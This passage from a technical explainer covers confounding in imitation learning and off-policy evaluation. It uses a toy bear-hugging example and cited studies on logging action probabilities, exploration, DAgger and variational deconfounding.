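No test of the expert's log could have established that independence, but the clone's developers know it because they built the mechanism that chooses its actions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about the system that places advertisements on Bing, which it describes with eight equations. The designer wrote six, including those that select the advertisements and set the prices. The other two, which describe what users search for and what they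 click on, are unknown.

Unrecorded conditions can confound records of human decisions. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) describes a business whose staff step in to balance supply and demand during severe weather or large live events. Nobody records these conditions, so they confound the historical data. In the company's experiments, a rule fixed in advance assigns the treatments, so this confounding does not arise.

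Developers still have to keep the right records. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a system they built at Microsoft that logs, for each decision, the circumstances x, the action a, the reward r, and the probability p with which the system chose that action. Importance weighting can then use known probabilities instead of estimated ones. The same log can be used to evaluate many policies, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that evaluating a billion policies takes only as much data as 21 separate live trials.

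When an action is a whole paragraph of text, the probability of any particular paragraph is tiny. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes logging an alternative that the system could have shown but did not, together with the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a chatbot drafts a friendly answer and a plain one for each user and tosses a coin to decide which to send. The difference in average outcome between users who got the friendly draft and users who got the plain one is then a causal effect, even if hidden facts about the users shaped the drafts. However, it is the effect of this chatbot's friendly answers, which may also be longer than its plain ones. Writing a second draft doubles the amount of text the system must generate, and many firms do not log probabilities because computing them over a large catalogue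 takes too much computation.

### A variable between the inputs and the action

Information that a partial model omits can confound it. The remedy that Rezende and colleagues propose does not require the model to predict everything the agent sees. Developers control the inside of the agent, so they can pick any variable z through which all its information must pass on the way to the action. The agent first draws z based on its internal state, and then draws the action from π(a | z). For one decision, the value of a new policy ψ is

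E[Y | do(ψ)] = Σ_z P(z) Σ_a ψ(a | z) · E[Y | a, z]

This is back-door adjustment with z in place of the bear. For a sequence, the model also learns to predict each z from earlier values of z and the actions taken.

Rezende and colleagues consider several choices of z. The agent's entire internal state would work but is hard to predict. Its list of action probabilities is smaller. If the agent explores by sometimes replacing its intended action with a random one, z can be the intended action, which is smaller still.

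Suppose an agent can see the bear and intends to hug as often as the expert does, 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. On one visit in ten, it ignores its intention and picks hugging or running at random. The log omits the bear but includes the intention:

| Intended action | Action taken | Visits in 1,000 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| hug | hug | 475 | 0.85 |
| hug | run | 25 | 0 |
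| run | hug | 25 | −0.35 |
| run | run | 475 | 0 |

The average over all 500 hugs is 0.79. Weighting the two kinds of hug by how often the agent had each intention gives the value of a blind hug, 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25. The same table gives 0.425 for always following the intention and −0.175 for always doing the opposite. Without the random actions, the third row would be empty and the value of a blind hug could not be identified.

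Rezende and colleagues first compared ordinary and corrected partial models by calculation, assuming that each fitted its data perfectly. The data came from 500 random policies for a forest with no option to stay at home. Planning with the corrected model always gave a plan at least as good as the policy that produced the data, and the plan's predicted value was achievable. The ordinary model overestimated the value of its plans more as that policy improved. With data from a perfect expert, it predicted a utility of 1, although the best achievable average is 0.5.

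Models were then trained on an agent that, like the bear expert, went to the forest half the time and, once there, chose the right action 90 per cent of the time. A new policy was trained entirely inside each model. Across 50 runs, policies from the ordinary model were predicted to earn more than the 0.6 for staying at home, but they earned less than 0.6. Policies from the corrected model earned 0.6, as predicted.

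The ordinary model also led to lower scores in a small version of Pac-Man. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted that the agent would find food about half the time, while the ordinary model overestimated its chances. Later in training, the agent's behaviour became almost deterministic, and the corrected model overestimated them too. Rezende and colleagues say that continued random exploration would prevent this.

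The size of the benefit depends on how the agent plans. MuZero, a planning method that normally uses an ordinary partial model, performed surprisingly well in random environments, partly because it also estimates the value of its first action, and this estimate is not confounded.

### How confounding returns

An intended action is a safe summary because the agent's information can affect the actual action only through the intended one. Other summaries may leave out information the agent used. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows what happens when a recommender system knows what kind of user it is serving but does not log this.

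In their example, a minority of users always like one item and the rest never do, while everyone likes the other item 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the minority is 40 per cent of users and the system recommends the better item for each user 90 per cent of the time. Then 36 per cent of all users see the niche item and like it, and 6 per cent see it and don't. Its average in the log is 0.36/0.42 ≈ 0.86, higher than the popular item's 0.70, but it would average only 0.40 if everyone saw it.

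Analysts often check such logs by testing whether the importance weights average 1. Here the log contains the niche item 42 per cent of the time, so an analyst evaluating a policy of always showing it would give those records a weight of 1/0.42 and the others 0. These weights average exactly 1, so the check passes. Jeunen and London prove that this happens for every target policy if the analyst estimates the probabilities from the same incomplete log. Recording the system's actual probabilities, 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for the other, would have prevented the error.

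Confounding can also return when people override the system. Agarwal and colleagues report that editors at the news site MSN sometimes fix a story in place, and that typical systems log only the editors' choice, so the recorded probability belongs to an action the system did not choose. When the researchers overrode 10 per cent of the actions in a day's training data, the trained policy's estimated performance was 3.0 times its performance on test data. With correct logs, the estimate and the test result always agreed to within 5 per cent. An editor who knows which stories will do well introduces confounding as well as this logging error.

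Suppose a ranger watches the blind clone and pulls it away from 200 of the 250 grizzlies it tries to hug. If the log includes only completed hugs, it contains 300, with an average utility of (250 − 25)/300 = 0.75, so hugging once again looks better than staying at home.

Developers can repair part of this by logging the clone's choice as well as what happened. Its 500 attempted hugs earned 225, so attempting a hug while the ranger is on duty is correctly valued at 0.45. The value without the ranger depends on how the 200 prevented hugs would have gone. If each could have earned anything from −0.5 to 1, that value lies between 0.25 and 0.85. To narrow the range, developers would need the ranger to let the clone hug grizzlies on some randomly chosen visits.

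### What the imitator's log leaves open

Positivity can still fail, even if the developers carefully record the clone's inputs. If the clone can see the bear and copies a perfect expert, it never hugs a grizzly, so its log has no examples of that action.

Developers also cannot calculate a policy's value from a log that lacks information the policy uses. Suppose a new agent will hear growls and hug only when there are none. At the earlier growl rates (90 per cent for grizzlies and 20 per cent for teddies), this policy is worth 0.375. The blind clone's log does not include growls, so its developers can conclude only that the policy is worth between −0.25 (if it hugged every grizzly and no teddies) and 0.5 (if it hugged every teddy and no grizzlies). Similarly, models that use z can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, earlier actions and z. For other policies, Rezende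 and colleagues recommend collecting new data and retraining.

The correction covers only changes of policy. Rezende and colleagues left changes in the environment to future work, and such changes can matter within days. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two. On the second day it got 73 per cent as many clicks as a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day it got 46 per cent as many as one trained on the third day's data.

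A new policy sometimes changes the environment. Bottou and colleagues point out that showing people too many irrelevant advertisements teaches them to ignore advertisements. Records of single pages do not capture this effect, so the researchers advise also tracking signs of continued user and advertiser satisfaction.

### When the clone does as well as the expert

About 50 visits each by the expert and the clone would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 0.425 and 0.125. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 5,000 visits each, so a small trial that shows no difference is weak evidence that the clone matches the expert.

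Equal averages can also be a coincidence. The less skilled expert, who hugs 60 per cent of teddies and 20 per cent of grizzlies, has an average utility of 0.25. A policy of hugging every bear has the same average, though it uses no information about the bear. Comparing whole distributions of utility is a stricter test, and it distinguishes these two policies because 10 per cent of the expert's visits end badly, compared with 50 per cent under the other policy.

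If the distributions match as well, that is good evidence that the imitator has the information it needs. It does not prove imitability, because that requires a match in every model that fits the diagram, and a trial takes place in only one of them.

A match between the expert and the imitator also doesn't determine the value of a third policy. A perfect expert and a clone that can see the bear both average 0.5, but neither log includes hugging a grizzly, so a policy of always hugging could average anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

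The clone's log adds information when the expert makes mistakes. If a clone sees the bear and copies the usual expert, it hugs about 50 grizzlies in a thousand visits, as the expert did. The developers can be sure that hidden information didn't influence which grizzlies the clone hugged, but they had to assume this about the expert.

### Adding randomness

Developers can fill the remaining gaps by making an agent act at random some of the time and logging the probability of each action it takes. This can be slow and expensive. Bottou and colleagues point out that a controlled experiment requires a working version of each change and typically takes a couple of months in their business.

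In other fields, the main cost is harm. The table compares three ways of gathering a thousand visits, first with the usual utilities and then with a grizzly hug worth −10:

| Who chooses | Grizzly hugs | Average utility | Average if a grizzly hug is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 0.425 | −0.05 |
| Expert, with one action in ten random | 70 | 0.395 | −0.27 |
| Clone that cannot see the bear | 250 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

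Adding a little randomness to a well-informed agent worsens outcomes much less here than running a badly informed one. The trial can also stop as soon as the answer is clear. Stopping early does not help with rare disasters, because even 3,000 hugs without an accident are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident rate of one in a thousand. Developers can restrict the random choices to actions whose worst outcome is tolerable, but then the trial does not identify the value of the other actions.

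### Asking the expert

Another option is to run the imitator and ask the expert what to do in each situation the imitator reaches. In the standard version, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), developers add the expert's answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat. The expert must be available during training and know the hidden facts of each new situation.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, examine when this works. They again use the five slot machines, of which only the expert knows the best, and vary how often the expert makes mistakes and how often the feedback is wrong. They compare two imitators over 2,000 pulls. One treats its past pulls as interventions, as an imitator trained on its own experience would, and it matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The other treats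 its past pulls as the expert's. It also matched the expert in some settings, but in others it kept repeating its first pull and was right only one time in five. A slight change in the settings could be enough to make it fail.

A proven bound limits how far an imitator's average utility per step can fall below the expert's over a long run. When the imitator trains with expert queries, as in DAgger, the bound is the error that remains in the long run multiplied by H, the most utility the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. For cloning, the bound instead adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones made before the imitator had learned anything. In simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed, giving the imitator a short history made cloning worse but did not do the same harm to DAgger. The bound for expert queries is of little use when an early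 mistake is fatal, because H is then very large.

The expert's answers give the action to take, but not the utility the other actions would earn. They also don't help a blind clone that gets one chance with each bear, because it still cannot tell which answer applies. But they can make its log more informative. If developers record the expert's advice for each visit while the clone keeps hugging at random, they can treat the advice as the intended action. Hugs that the expert advised average 0.85 and the others −0.35, so developers can calculate the value of following the advice, ignoring it or doing the opposite. Bareinboim and colleagues develop a related kind of randomisation for agents that consider their own first intention before acting.

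Shao and colleagues note that in many fields no expert is available to answer questions. Their alternative uses only demonstrations, but it requires the assumptions about noise that make the history a valid instrument.

### Inferring what the expert knew

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, replace the expert's answers with the imitator's own exploration. Their method has three parts:

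1. The imitator explores without access to the hidden factor, and a neural network learns to infer that factor from how the environment responds. The imitator's choices carry no extra information about it, so the network cannot learn to rely on them.
2. The network infers the factor behind each expert demonstration, and the imitator learns to copy the expert given the inferred factor.
3. In use, the imitator keeps updating its estimate of the factor and does what the expert would do if the estimate were right.

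Learning by running the imitator requires stored demonstrations and access to the environment, but no recorded utility or further help from the expert. The hidden factor must stay the same throughout each episode and affect how the environment responds.

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone can be enough under very strong conditions. There must be infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long, and each must include every action in every state infinitely often. An analyst could then work out from each demonstration how its environment behaves and what its expert does. The imitator would give most weight to the demonstrations whose environments behave like its own. The conditions fail if an expert never takes some action, such as hugging a grizzly, however long the demonstrations are.

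With the five slot machines, the method came close to the ideal imitator that treats its past actions as interventions, while ordinary cloning reproduced the self-delusion almost exactly. The method was then tested on three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. In the other two, only the expert knew exactly how fast to run or where to go. The method clearly beat cloning in all three tasks, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. GAIL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that also trains in the environment, beat cloning only on the lander task.

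These tests used an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, and the researchers did not try to reduce the amount of exploration, which matters when exploring is dangerous. In their opening example, human drivers slow down because they have heard that ice is forecast. A car without the forecast can learn to recognise ice from how the road responds, but only by driving on it.
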